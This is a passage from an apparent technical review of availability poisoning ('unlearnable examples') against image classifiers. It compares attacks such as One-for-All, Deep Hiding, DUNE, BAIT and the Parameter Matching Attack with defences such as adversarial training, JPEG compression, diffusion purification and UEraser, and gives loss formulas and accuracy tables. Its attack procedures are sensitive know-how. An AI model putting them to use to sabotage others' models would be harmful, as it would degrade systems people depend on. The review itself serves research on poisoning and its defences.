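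When the victim retrained all the layers of a smaller CIFAR-10 network, the decision boundary hardly moved. Instead, the early layers changed so that the poison, a frog image altered to have nearly the same representation as the target aeroplane, was again represented close to other frogs, while the target's representation stayed where it was. Shafahi and colleagues then needed about 50 poison images, each with a faint copy of the target blended in, to succeed in up to 60% of attempts.

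Later work overcame this difficulty by simulating the victim's training. In a successful *MetaPoison* attack on a network trained from scratch, Huang and colleagues found that the target's representation moved towards the poison class during training. They suggest that the 50 poison images had taken on so many of the target's features that the network could no longer separate them from the target.

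If the victim trains from scratch, moving an image's representation in the attacker's network achieves nothing by itself, because the victim's network does not exist yet and may represent the image differently. The noise has to add a pattern to the image that the new network will learn.

Feature collision also has a protective use. Zhang and colleagues cite Fawkes, a 2020 tool that moves the representations of a user's photographs towards those of another person, so that a model trained on them fails to recognise the user in clean photographs. The user needs no labelled dataset, but knows that all the photographs show the same person and can give them all the same target.

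### One-for-All: descriptions as targets

The One-for-All generator of Chen and colleagues uses text descriptions as targets. Let $E_I$ and $E_T$ be CLIP's image and text networks. The generator $G$ receives an image and CLIP's representation of it, and produces the perturbed image

$$x'=x+G\big(E_I(x),\,x\big).$$

One half of the generator compresses the image into a short code. Chen and colleagues append the CLIP representation to this code, and the other half expands the result into noise. The CLIP representation replaces the random numbers that *Unlearnable Clusters* feeds to its generators. It gives the generator information about what the image shows, so one generator can produce noise for all images.

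Training lowers the loss

$$d\big(E_I(x'),E_T(\hat t)\big)-\frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}d\big(E_I(x'),E_T(\tilde t_j)\big),$$

where $\hat t$ is the description least similar to the perturbed image, $\tilde t_1,\dots,\tilde t_k$ are the most similar ones, $d$ is a distance based on cosine similarity, and $\lambda$ balances the two terms. Chen and colleagues chose $k=5$ because it moved images furthest from their closest descriptions.

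Zhang and colleagues list One-for-All with the push methods, but its loss both pushes and pulls. The loss compares the perturbed image only with descriptions, never with the original image. These descriptions can change during training because the procedure selects them by their distance from the perturbed image.

Chen and colleagues trained the generator for 200 passes through ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The generator can then perturb a new image in a single forward pass, without further training. The attacker uses no class labels at any stage.

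The table shows ResNet-18's test accuracy in per cent on datasets that the generator had not seen. In the last two columns, the victim used labels merged into 20 classes.

| Dataset | Clean, original classes | One-for-All, original classes | Clean, merged classes | One-for-All, merged classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 43.68 | 3.10 | 42.16 | 7.24 |
| Flowers | 84.47 | 15.15 | 75.67 | 29.58 |
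| Cars | 40.43 | 6.69 | 56.95 | 19.21 |
| Food | 65.45 | 17.18 | 62.96 | 19.19 |
| SUN397 | 50.40 | 16.01 | 56.14 | 28.74 |

Accuracy on Pets with the original classes was close to chance, but the victim networks learned something useful from the other four datasets. With the original classes, One-for-All did more damage to all three networks than cluster patterns, Contrastive Poisoning and Transferable Unlearnable Examples on every dataset except Cars. Chen and colleagues attribute the exception to the small number of cars in ImageNet and to the varying image sizes in Cars, which required resizing.

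Contrastive Poisoning was surprisingly strong in this comparison, lowering ResNet-18's accuracy on Pets to 15.34%. But Chen and colleagues adapted the noise to each new dataset by mixing existing patterns, which suggests they used patterns shared by whole classes. The result therefore doesn't show that the label-free version harms supervised models.

One-for-All works less well on small images. Its generator takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, so Chen and colleagues had to enlarge CIFAR images before perturbing them, and they attribute the weaker results to detail lost in resizing. Accuracy fell by 58.5% on CIFAR-10 and 70.1% on CIFAR-100, less than with Contrastive Poisoning or Transferable Unlearnable Examples, whose finished patterns are easy to resize.

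One-for-All gives every image its own noise, yet it still harms supervised victims, probably because similar images receive similar noise. Two images of terriers, for example, have much the same closest descriptions and probably the same least similar one, so the generator moves both in the same direction. Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation, which could be done by exchanging noise between similar images.

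### Deep Hiding: a picture for each class

Meng, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Deep Hiding for Robust Unlearnable Examples*, hide a second picture inside each training image. A photograph of a snake might contain an invisible desk, and the victim then learns to look for desks. Zhang and colleagues mark the method as label-free, but its procedure reads labels:

1. K-means groups captions of photographs by their CLIP representations. The attacker picks as many distinct groups as the dataset has classes and takes the most central caption from each.
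2. Two image-generation models, Stable Diffusion and ControlNet, draw pictures that match each caption and the outlines in its photograph.
3. The attacker assigns one caption to each class. In the class-wise version, every image in the class hides the same picture. In the sample-wise version, the pictures share an outline but differ in texture.
4. A hiding network merges each training image with its hidden picture, mostly in the fine detail, and the attacker clips the change to 8/255.

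The hiding network trains to keep the result close to the original image and to make the hidden picture recoverable. A further term in its loss is

$$\sum_{i,j:\;y_i=y_j}\mathrm{dis}\big(\mathcal{G}(x'_i-x_i),\,\mathcal{G}(x'_j-x_j)\big),$$

where $x'_i-x_i$ is the noise on image $i$, $\mathcal{G}$ is a pretrained ResNet-18 and dis is the cosine distance. The sum runs over pairs of images with the same label and makes their noise look alike to the network. Meng and colleagues trained the hiding network on 100 ImageNet classes and reused it for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. An attacker with the finished network therefore needs labels only to decide which picture goes into which image.

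Deep Hiding is thus label-guided, and it hardly belongs with the push methods. No term in its loss rewards distance from the original representation.

The attack is effective against supervised victims. ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.59% to 10.08% with class-wise pictures and 12.93% with sample-wise ones. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy fell to 2.42% and 2.70%. *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) retested the attack on CIFAR-10 and measured 10.28% accuracy. The sample-wise version is much weaker against a vision transformer, which reached 65.70% on CIFAR-10, compared with 9.99% under the class-wise version. Neither version has much effect on SimCLR, which kept over 71% accuracy, compared with 74.03% on clean images.

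Meng and colleagues also tested hidden pictures that are unrelated to the class. The table shows ResNet-18's percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Hidden pictures | Without the same-class loss | With the same-class loss |
|---|---|---|
| A random picture for each image | 94.38 | 94.50 |
| One random picture for each class | 21.82 | 9.99 |
| Different pictures with a shared caption and outline in each class | 10.58 | 12.93 |

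Hiding a separately chosen random picture in each image did no measurable harm, even when the hiding network was trained with the same-class loss. Hiding the same random picture in every image of a class lowered accuracy by more than 70 percentage points. The pictures can therefore be arbitrary as long as images with the same label hide similar ones. A label-free attacker could group the images into clusters automatically and assign a picture to each cluster, but Meng and colleagues did not try this.

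Two older image-hiding methods, designed for other attacks, also failed as availability attacks. Models trained on the poisoned images still reached 93.58% accuracy with Poison Ink, which adds noise along an image's contours, and 85.21% with AdvINN, which computes a separate target picture for each image. Meng and colleagues think both methods' noise is too closely tied to the image to replace its content.

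These tests come close to measuring the effect of displacement without a common pattern, but none records how far the images' representations moved. Random hidden pictures may have moved the representations very little.

### Entangled Features: displacement with labels

Entangled Features (EntF) uses labels to move representations directly, aiming to make different classes overlap. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?*, designed it against victims that use adversarial training, which means they deliberately perturb their training images as they learn.

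The attacker first trains a reference network and averages the representations of each class $y$ to find its centre $\mu_y$. In their survey of unlearnable data, Li and colleagues describe two versions:

$$\text{EntF-push:}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\|\Phi(x+\delta)-\mu_y\|,\qquad \text{EntF-pull:}\;\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\|\Phi(x+\delta)-\mu_{y'}\|,$$

where $y'$ is the nearest other class. Both versions need labels to compute the centres. EntF-push also needs the image's label to know which centre to avoid, and EntF-pull needs it to exclude the image's own class.

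EntF has little effect on ordinary training. Meng and colleagues measured 91.50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-18 trained on poisoned images, compared with 94.59% for one trained on clean images. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 72.55% and 75.82%. They do not specify which version of EntF they used. Zhu and colleagues also found EntF ineffective against standard training. They estimated that the victim's representations of clean and perturbed images still had a lot in common, much as they did after training on clean data.

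One possible reason is that the displaced images of a class have no common destination. EntF-push moves every dog image away from the average dog, but not towards any particular target. EntF-pull moves each dog image towards the nearest other class, so some may move towards cats and others towards horses. The labels determine what each image moves away from, but they do not give the victim a consistent pattern to learn.

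Another explanation is the reference network, which was itself adversarially trained, and Fowl and colleagues' noise largely failed with such a surrogate. An ordinary victim can also learn from fragile features that an adversarially trained network ignores, and EntF may leave these intact. Wen and colleagues likewise distinguish the features that matter for ordinary victims from those that matter for adversarially trained ones, and propose a hybrid attack to harm both kinds of victim. Computing EntF with an ordinary reference network would help separate the two explanations.

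### Giving each class a common destination

An experiment with three-dimensional shapes instead of photographs also suggests that scattering a class is not enough. *Toward Availability Attacks in 3D Point Clouds* (2024) uses a loss that spreads out each class's representations and brings different classes closer together. This loss does not target any particular wrong class, so the attack also raises the ordinary classification loss. The combination worked slightly better than error-maximising noise alone.

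MI-UE, the 2026 attack of Zhu and colleagues, pulls the images of a class towards one another instead of scattering them. Zhang and colleagues class it as feature collision, although the images do not converge on a chosen target.

DUNE, the method that Wang and colleagues introduced in 2026, moves a whole class towards another class. For an image with label $y$, it lowers the cross-entropy loss for

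$$y^*=(y+3)\bmod k,$$

where $k$ is the number of classes. Wang and colleagues describe this as bringing the image's features closer to those of the shifted class, but the loss measures predictions, not distances between representations. The formula is essentially Fowl and colleagues' class-targeted noise. DUNE averages its gradients over five trained ResNet-18 surrogates and adds a colour shift shared by each class. The pixel noise alone lowered a ResNet-18 victim's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 28.59% with one surrogate and 12.77% with five. The colour shift alone, computed with one surrogate, lowered it to 32.41%.

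Like MI-UE, DUNE needs the true labels. Of the attacks on image classifiers that Zhang and colleagues list as representation-based, only One-for-All's procedure does not use them.

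## When the victim trains differently or removes the noise

Most of the accuracies given so far are for victims who start with random parameters, train only on perturbed images and take no precautions. Many real victims would adapt a pretrained network or add the images to a larger collection, without intending either as a defense. Others may suspect the noise and try to remove it.

### Pretrained weights

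Training from scratch takes a lot of labelled data, so practitioners commonly start from a network someone else trained. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li and colleagues tested whether unlearnable examples still work in this case. The victims were networks pretrained on ImageNet, with all layers then trained on perturbed images at a low learning rate. The table compares ResNet-18's test accuracy, in per cent, with its accuracy when trained from scratch. BAIT is Li and colleagues' own attack, and Game Unlearnable Examples come from a noise generator trained against a classifier in a game.

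| Noise | CIFAR-10, from scratch | CIFAR-10, pretrained | CIFAR-100, pretrained | House numbers (SVHN), pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.10 | 55.73 | 90.96 |
| Error-minimising | 16.42 | 61.82 | 55.53 | 37.55 |
| Robust error-minimising | 15.18 | 74.46 | 55.22 | 76.45 |
| Transferable Unlearnable Examples | 10.67 | 82.72 | 55.20 | 41.15 |
| Synthetic patches | 13.54 | 54.20 | 36.98 | 38.91 |
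| Game Unlearnable Examples | 13.25 | 23.17 | 54.09 | 39.68 |
| One-for-All | 41.34 | 65.70 | 33.67 | 81.47 |
| BAIT | 10.18 | 14.40 | 20.77 | 14.37 |

On CIFAR-10, pretraining protects the victim from most of this noise, but even on clean images these victims score about ten points below the usual result from scratch. Some figures in the from-scratch column are also less certain. Those for error-minimising noise, Transferable Unlearnable Examples and synthetic patches match the original papers to the last digit, so Li and colleagues probably copied them instead of training new victims.

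The table is a rare direct comparison of a label-free attack, One-for-All, with label-guided ones, and neither kind has a general advantage in it. On CIFAR-100, One-for-All did more damage than every other attack except BAIT, while error-minimising noise had practically no effect. On the house numbers, One-for-All did the least damage of all, possibly because its generator learned from ImageNet's photographs of objects and animals.

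Li and colleagues think that a pretrained network already links images to their content, so it relies less on shortcuts. When they replaced its layers one after another with randomly initialised ones, the noise gradually regained its effect. They also found that the parameters of a network trained from scratch on error-minimising noise move very little during training. A pretrained network's parameters move about as far as they do on clean images, and its test accuracy rises along with its training accuracy.

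BAIT tries to make the noise stronger than the content. Let $x^i$ be an image of class $i$ and $\delta^i$ the pattern for that class. The attacker solves

$$\min_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta^*}(x^i+\delta^j),\,y^j\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^*\in\arg\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x^i+\delta^i),\,y^i\big),$$

where $j$ is a different class from $i$. The second part imitates the victim, who trains a pretrained network on dogs with the dog pattern and cats with the cat pattern. The first part then adjusts the cat pattern until it makes this network answer "cat" even when the picture shows a dog. In practice, the attacker simulates one training update at a time and adjusts a generator, whose noise they average into one pattern per class. The wrong class is at first the one the network most easily confuses with the true one, then a random one, and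 finally the least similar one. With only the first of these stages, the CIFAR-10 victim scored 23.68% instead of 14.40%.

Li and colleagues also recomputed error-minimising noise with a pretrained surrogate, but the victim still reached 59.84% accuracy, so pretraining the surrogate was not enough on its own. BAIT also works when the victim's network was pretrained on different data. A CIFAR-10 victim pretrained on CIFAR-100 reached 20.58%. BAIT uses labels throughout, so a data owner without labels cannot use it.

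### Frozen early layers

Some victims keep part of the pretrained network fixed, which saves computation. In *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested victims that freeze two of ResNet-18's four blocks of layers, and found that CIFAR-10 accuracy depended heavily on which two were frozen.

| Noise | Trained from scratch | Last two blocks frozen | First two blocks frozen |
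|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.40 | 93.42 | 90.54 |
| Error-minimising | 18.47 | 43.15 | 64.93 |
| Robust error-minimising | 17.25 | 24.83 | 45.76 |
| NTGA | 11.83 | 14.57 | 67.12 |
| Autoregressive | 13.91 | 12.41 | 79.27 |

To trace the noise through the network, Wang and colleagues measured the relative change it causes in a layer's output $\Phi$:

$$\frac{\|\Phi(x+\delta)-\Phi(x)\|_2}{\|\Phi(x)\|_2}.$$

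In a network trained from scratch on perturbed images, this ratio grows from layer to layer. With frozen early layers it stays small, and the outputs for the clean and perturbed versions of an image have a cosine similarity above 0.98 in the first two blocks. The later layers, the only ones still learning, receive little of the noise. Wang and colleagues attribute this to frequency. Natural images have most of their energy in slowly varying patterns, which the early layers have learned to respond to, while the noise has relatively more energy in finer detail.

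They call the early layers a semantic filter, which suggests that small unnatural changes cannot get past them. But error-maximising noise, which they did not test, changes a trained network's predictions within the same budget. Pretrained layers probably stop only noise that wasn't designed against them. Autoregressive noise also suggests a simpler explanation. A network recognises this noise with small filters that match the noise's coefficients, and it would normally learn those filters in its early layers, which it can't do if the victim freezes those layers.

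Noise made for the right layers does get through. When the attacker used the victim's exact pretrained weights, accuracy fell to about 28%, but victims with other pretrained weights scored 45% or more. Wang and colleagues therefore designed a less specific attack, Shallow Semantic Camouflage. It follows the error-minimising recipe, except that the surrogate $f_\theta$ trains on

$$\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)+\lambda\,\big\|\mathrm{Gram}\big(g_\theta(x+\delta)\big)-\mathrm{Gram}\big(g_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\big)\big\|_F^2.$$

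Here $g_\theta$ gives the output of the surrogate's early layers, and $g_{\mathrm{ref}}$ gives that of a fixed reference network. A Gram matrix records how strongly each pair of channels is active together, which roughly describes texture. The added term makes the early layers respond to the perturbed image much as they would to an ordinary one, so the noise has to take effect in later layers.

When the first convolution and first block were frozen at their ImageNet values, victims of this attack reached 32.96% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while victims of seven earlier attacks reached between 46.88% and 66.77%. The noise is less effective if the victim's pretraining attached extra classifiers to the early layers, which makes those layers more selective. Accuracy was then 47.17%, or 55.29% with the strongest version of this pretraining. The seven earlier attacks do not include BAIT or any label-free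 design, so the performance of those attacks against frozen layers is unknown.

### Mixing in clean images

A victim may train on a mix of perturbed images and clean ones from another source. The perturbed images can fail to improve accuracy beyond what the clean images alone would give, which is enough for an owner protecting their images, or they can reduce it below that level, which is what a saboteur needs. To distinguish these cases, the test accuracy of the model trained on the mix must be compared with that of a model trained only on the clean images.

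Most attacks make the poisoned images of little use to a victim who also has clean ones, but don't make them harmful. When Huang and colleagues trained on a clean fifth of CIFAR-10, adding the other four-fifths with error-minimising noise raised accuracy by 2.5 points. In the survey *SoK*, Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a tenth of each class left clean. Accuracy was 74.59% when the rest carried sample-wise error-minimising noise, 78.68% with the One-Pixel Shortcut and 81.59% with Transferable Unlearnable Examples. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on a clean tenth alone and reached 81.01%. The six-point shortfall with error-minimising noise is only weak evidence of harm, because the two studies used different training settings.

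Sample-wise Contrastive Poisoning, which needs no labels, clearly harmed victim models trained with contrastive learning when 90% of the images carried noise, but did almost no harm when half the images carried noise.

Yu and Sakuma (2025), in *Beyond Full Poisoning*, try to cause harm even when part of the data is clean. They argue that the usual two-level problem works against itself in this case. The victim lowers the loss on clean images, while the attacker tries to raise the loss on other clean images from the same source. Their Parameter Matching Attack replaces the attacker's goal with a concrete network to imitate. The attacker trains this network on some clean images together with their own images under random wrong labels, so it performs badly. They then look for noise that minimises

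$$d\big(\theta^*(\text{clean}\cup\text{perturbed}),\;\theta^*(\text{clean}\cup\text{mislabelled})\big),$$

where $\theta^*$ stands for the parameters that result from training on the data in brackets and $d$ measures the distance between two sets of parameters. The procedure trains both networks side by side and adjusts the noise at each step to bring them closer. The released images keep their correct labels, though the attacker must know those labels to replace them with wrong ones. They also need clean images similar to the victim's, for which they can hold back some of their own.

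Yu and Sakuma report that their attack is the first to lower accuracy by more than 30% when part of the training data is clean. If that means percentage points, a CIFAR-10 victim's accuracy would fall to around 64%, far below the 81% that training on only a clean tenth of the data can reach. A victim who knows each image's source would then do better to discard the perturbed images. The attack would therefore harm only victims who can't tell the sources apart or never compare them.

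### Seven defences against label-guided noise

Other victims try to defeat the noise. The widest comparison is in *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples*, where Wang and colleagues introduced DUNE. On CIFAR-10, they tested seven defences against 13 attacks, all of which need labels. The table shows ResNet-18's test accuracy in per cent for most of them.

| Noise | No defence | Adversarial training | Greyscale | JPEG | ECLIPSE | Orthogonal projection | UEraser |
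|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising | 18.3 | 69.7 | 89.1 | 78.9 | 82.1 | 64.4 | 82.1 |
| Error-maximising, class-targeted | 31.4 | 82.8 | 21.0 | 81.3 | 86.3 | 46.4 | 66.5 |
| Random, class-wise | 17.9 | 84.7 | 60.9 | 81.1 | 87.1 | 89.4 | 90.2 |
| Synthetic patches | 22.7 | 81.2 | 67.8 | 79.5 | 84.6 | 89.7 | 85.9 |
| Autoregressive | 11.7 | 83.8 | 38.9 | 81.3 | 87.2 | 29.5 | 45.8 |
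| One-Pixel Shortcut | 25.3 | 40.3 | 27.3 | 80.9 | 61.5 | 89.0 | 46.6 |
| CUDA | 25.5 | 49.3 | 22.9 | 43.3 | 34.2 | 28.7 | 40.8 |
| Deep Hiding | 10.3 | 49.4 | 14.0 | 81.2 | 87.2 | 82.7 | 46.1 |
| Robust error-minimising | 25.8 | 59.1 | 66.2 | 81.0 | 82.1 | 30.2 | 43.3 |
| Stable error-minimising | 15.9 | 32.4 | 31.9 | 81.6 | 85.8 | 16.0 | 39.3 |
| DUNE | 13.3 | 25.0 | 10.2 | 28.9 | 57.5 | 12.8 | 19.6 |

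For every attack except DUNE, at least one of the seven defences restores accuracy to above 70%. The seventh, COIN, applies random distortions designed to undo blurring, and raised accuracy on CUDA images to 72.0%.

### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the victim adds to each image the small change $\eta$ that raises the loss most, then learns from the result. If the victim allows changes as large as the attacker's budget $\epsilon$, then

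$$\max_{\|\eta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta+\eta),y\big)\;\ge\;\mathcal{L}\big(f(x),y\big),$$

because one of the permitted changes is $\eta=-\delta$, which removes the noise exactly. A network that keeps this worst-case loss low must therefore classify the clean original correctly too, although the victim never sees it. The victim doesn't need to know anything about the noise except its size.

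The method needs several extra gradient computations per update to find the worst change. It also makes the finished network less accurate on clean images, because the network cannot use any feature that a small change could imitate. The highest accuracy in the column, 84.7%, is about ten points below what ResNet-18 normally achieves with clean data.

Attackers replied in 2022 with robust error-minimising noise, which anticipates the victim's changes:

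$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon_u}\;\max_{\|\eta\|_\infty\le\epsilon_a}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta+\eta),y\big)\Big].$$

The noise $\delta$ should keep the loss low even after the worst change $\eta$. By the inequality above, $\epsilon_a$ must be smaller than $\epsilon_u$ for the noise to do this without teaching the network about clean images. A victim who allows larger changes can avoid the attack but loses more accuracy. Stable error-minimising noise, a later variant, is trained against random changes instead of the worst ones, and in this comparison it resists adversarial training much better.

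The inequality does not cover attacks that exceed the victim's limit. The One-Pixel Shortcut can turn a black pixel white, CUDA blurs the whole image, and DUNE adds a colour shift on top of its 8/255 noise. All three keep the victim's accuracy below 50%.

### Compression and purification

Converting images to greyscale is the simplest defence. It removes most error-minimising noise, which consists largely of smooth colour patterns, but leaves the fine detail of error-maximising noise in place. An attacker who expects this defence can include the conversion when computing the noise. Zhang and colleagues note that a variant called GrayAugs already did this in 2021.

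JPEG compression, by contrast, works best against weak, finely detailed noise. It divides an image into blocks of eight by eight pixels, describes each block as a mixture of smooth and rapidly varying patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern, most coarsely for the finest detail. This rounding reduces such noise to zero. Victims of nine of the 11 attacks in the table scored between 78.9% and 81.6% after compression. This narrow range suggests that the compression itself, rather than any remaining noise, limited their scores.

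Li and colleagues measured this loss of accuracy on their pretrained victims. At quality 10, the strongest setting, accuracy with clean images fell from 84.10% to 73.95%, and accuracy with error-minimising noise was slightly higher, at 74.46%. This setting removed the noise's effect, but also some of the image content. BAIT was more resistant. Its victims scored 15.91% at quality 90 and 27.48% at quality 20, then 68.08% at quality 10. Li and colleagues dismiss the last result because the images are visibly damaged. But a victim who wants a classifier has no reason to care how the training images look, and 68% is close to the clean result at the same setting.

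Generative models can remove noise with less loss of detail. ECLIPSE uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn noisy images into clean-looking ones. The victim first adds enough random noise to mask the attacker's pattern, then has the model remove both. This gave the best results in the comparison for several attacks, including Deep Hiding. It worked less well on the One-Pixel Shortcut, CUDA and DUNE, whose changes random noise does not easily mask. The victim also needs a diffusion model trained on similar clean images. D-VAE, another purification method, avoids this requirement by training a compression network on the perturbed images themselves to separate the noise from the rest.

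### Projection and detection

Orthogonal projection, which Sandoval-Segura and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses the attacker's shortcut against it. The victim fits a linear classifier to the perturbed images. Its weights give one direction in pixel space for each class, and if the noise is linearly separable, these directions should follow the noise. Let the columns of $Q$ be perpendicular vectors of length one that span them. The victim replaces each image by

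$$x'=x-QQ^{\top}x,$$

which removes everything that lies along those directions. For CIFAR-10, this takes away ten dimensions out of 3,072, so most of the content survives.

Projection tends to work better when the noise is linearly separable. It restores the victim's accuracy to about 89% against synthetic patches, class-wise random noise and the One-Pixel Shortcut, all of which give a class a nearly fixed pattern. With autoregressive noise, which a linear model can't separate, accuracy is only 29.5%. Error-minimising noise gives an accuracy between these figures even though it is linearly separable, probably because its patterns vary from image to image and the linear classifier finds only part of them.

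Hapuarachchi and Xiong found that a victim can detect noise such as NTGA's by checking whether the images are linearly separable, which ordinary photographs are not. Low training loss is another warning sign. According to *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* (2026), existing defences identify suspicious images by how quickly the network learns them. A victim may then discard those images, which defeats a saboteur who wants to damage the model, but not an owner who wants to keep the images out of training.

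### Augmentations that raise the loss

UEraser, a defence from 2023, makes several heavily altered versions of each training image and trains on the one with the highest loss. An alteration that breaks the shortcut raises the loss, so the victim tends to train on images in which the noise no longer works. UEraser uses three kinds of alteration, one of which shuffles the colour channels.

Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026) replace this small, hand-picked set with up to 18 operations, including shearing, colour changes and blurring, and search it with gradients. Their method, GAA, proceeds as follows:

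1. The victim trains a surrogate $f$ on the perturbed images until it relies on the shortcut, then holds it fixed.
2. They train an augmentation policy $T_\theta$, which combines three operations in a row, to maximise

$$\mathcal{L}\big(f(T_\theta(x)),y\big)-0.1\,\big\|\phi(T_\theta(x))-\phi(x)\big\|^2-0.1\,\big\|T_\theta(x)-x\big\|^2,$$

where $\phi$ gives the features of a pretrained network. The two penalties stop the policy from destroying the picture along with the noise.

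3. They train a new network on images altered by this policy. For the first 50 of 200 passes, they make several versions of each image and keep the one with the highest loss, as UEraser does.

Each search step uses a weighted blend of all the operations, so that the weights can be adjusted using gradients. The table gives ResNet-18's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent. Random search uses the same operations without gradients. GAA's policy comes from error-minimising noise unless noted otherwise.

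| Noise | Random search | GAA | UEraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.78 | 95.57 | 91.93 |
| Error-minimising | 77.29 | 80.00 | 83.88 |
| NTGA | 80.28 | 54.95 | 90.21 |
| NTGA, with a policy trained on NTGA | 80.28 | 85.88 | 90.21 |
| DeepConfuse | 90.44 | 70.34 | 89.66 |
| Autoregressive | 48.01 | 22.10 | 89.36 |

The gradients helped in both tests where the victim trained the policy on the kind of noise they faced. On other kinds, the results were mixed. The policy trained on error-minimising noise did much worse than random search on NTGA, DeepConfuse and autoregressive noise. But it scored 78.06%, against 70.76% for random search, on Self-Ensemble Protection, an attack that computes its noise from several stages of a surrogate's training. Dang and colleagues attribute the failure on autoregressive noise to the fact that it isn't linearly separable, unlike the noise the policy learned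 from. UEraser does better than GAA on every kind of noise they tested, although it is three years older and has far fewer operations. GAA's one advantage is that it doesn't reduce accuracy on clean images. Dang and colleagues propose GAA as a way to test new attacks, but it is weaker than UEraser for that purpose.

UEraser's results also depend on how long the victim trains. With autoregressive noise, it restored accuracy to 89.36% here but only to 45.8% in Wang and colleagues' comparison, where victims trained for 80 passes through the data instead of 200. Dang and colleagues note that UEraser needs long training, so some of the low figures in its column may reflect too little training.

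### The reply from DUNE

DUNE combines two kinds of noise because no single defence removes both. The pixel noise is mostly fine detail, which survives greyscale conversion. The colour noise adds a fixed amount to the red, green and blue values of every image in a class. Compression preserves this shift because it is the smoothest pattern an image can contain. Wang and colleagues find the shift by testing many candidates, without using gradients, and limit it with measures of visual similarity rather than a maximum change per pixel.

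Tests with each part alone confirm that the parts have different effects. All these victims are ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10, and the noise comes from five surrogates.

| Noise | Adversarial training | Greyscale | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise only | 77.50 | 9.82 | 80.65 |
| Colour shift only | 28.96 | 64.44 | 31.93 |
| Both | 24.41 | 11.85 | 31.18 |

A victim who knows this can subtract the average of each colour channel from every image, which removes a constant shift, and then use JPEG compression to reduce the pixel noise. When Wang and colleagues normalised each image's colour channels before compression, accuracy rose to 67.97%. That is well below the roughly 80% that the same treatment gives with other attacks, but the defence takes little compute and is more than twice as effective as JPEG alone.

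On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, DUNE loses its lead against the UEraser defence, which raised accuracy from 6.78% to 49.22%, about the same as it reached against synthetic patches (49.80%) and robust error-minimising noise (51.64%). DUNE remained strong against JPEG compression (7.93% accuracy) and adversarial training (15.00%). Wang and colleagues are right that DUNE resists more defences than its predecessors, but their comparison does not show that a determined victim cannot overcome it.

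### Defence tests of label-free noise

None of the large comparisons above includes Contrastive Poisoning, Unlearnable Clusters or One-for-All, so the evidence on label-free designs comes mainly from their developers, who tested them against different victims and defences.

He et al. tested defences against Contrastive Poisoning on victims that use contrastive learning. Adversarial training brought accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 79.3% in one test and 82.3% in another. Matrix completion, which deletes random pixels and fills them in from the rest of the image, brought it to 85.6% and 88.2%. Training on clean data gave 91.8%. These defences recover most of the accuracy lost to the noise, much as they do with label-guided noise. The inequality for adversarial training partly explains this, because it depends on the size of the noise, not on how the attacker computed it.

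*Unlearnable Clusters* tested four common augmentations, and accuracy stayed below 25% with each. This is little evidence of how it would compare with label-guided attacks, because its budget was twice as large and common augmentations are weak defences anyway. Li and colleagues tested pretrained victims with augmentations that cut out, paste together or blend parts of images. Under error-minimising noise, the victims' accuracy was between 51.60% and 68.70%, compared with 61.82% without these augmentations.

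The structure of each design suggests where it would be vulnerable. Unlearnable Clusters adds ten fixed patterns. A linear classifier might find them even though they don't correspond to the victim's classes, and projection might then remove them. Sample-wise contrastive noise has no recurring pattern to project away, but a victim that trains with labels hardly needs to remove it. One-for-All gives similar images similar noise, so it might resist projection better than fixed patterns do. Testing all three against the defences in Wang and colleagues' comparison, with the same victims and budget, would settle these points.

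### What low test accuracy proves

A test accuracy of 10% shows only that one kind of network, trained in one way for one task, did not learn from the images. *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (2025) tested unlearnable examples on Taskonomy, a set of indoor scenes annotated for many tasks, and found that networks still learned some of the tasks well, including dividing a scene into its parts.

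To test how far a poisoned network is from an accurate one, Zhang and colleagues took networks trained on perturbed images and fine-tuned them on a clean tenth of the training set, limiting how far the parameters could move. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, accuracy rose substantially, and it rose further when they loosened the limit. Networks trained on error-maximising noise recovered especially well, which fits Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' finding that such networks learn useful features. On ImageNet, networks seemed not to recover from the One-Pixel Shortcut and Transferable Unlearnable Examples, but these attacks had not lowered accuracy much in the first place.

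Zhang and colleagues conclude that the noise obstructs learning only superficially. The experiment is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because a network can learn a great deal from a clean tenth of CIFAR-10 alone. Showing that the poisoned network had learned the image content despite the noise would require comparing it with an untrained network adjusted in the same way.

*Provably Unlearnable Data Examples* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) looks for a guarantee instead of another test. It starts from a network with parameters $\hat\theta$, adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to them many times, and measures the clean test accuracy $A$ of each resulting network. The theorem, as Zhang and colleagues restate it, concerns networks whose parameters scatter in the same way around any point within a distance $\eta$ of $\hat\theta$. With probability at least $q$, such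 a network has an accuracy no higher than

$$\inf\Big\{t:\Pr\big[A(\hat\theta+\kappa)\le t\big]\ge\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(q)+\eta/\sigma\big)\Big\},\qquad \kappa\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2I),$$

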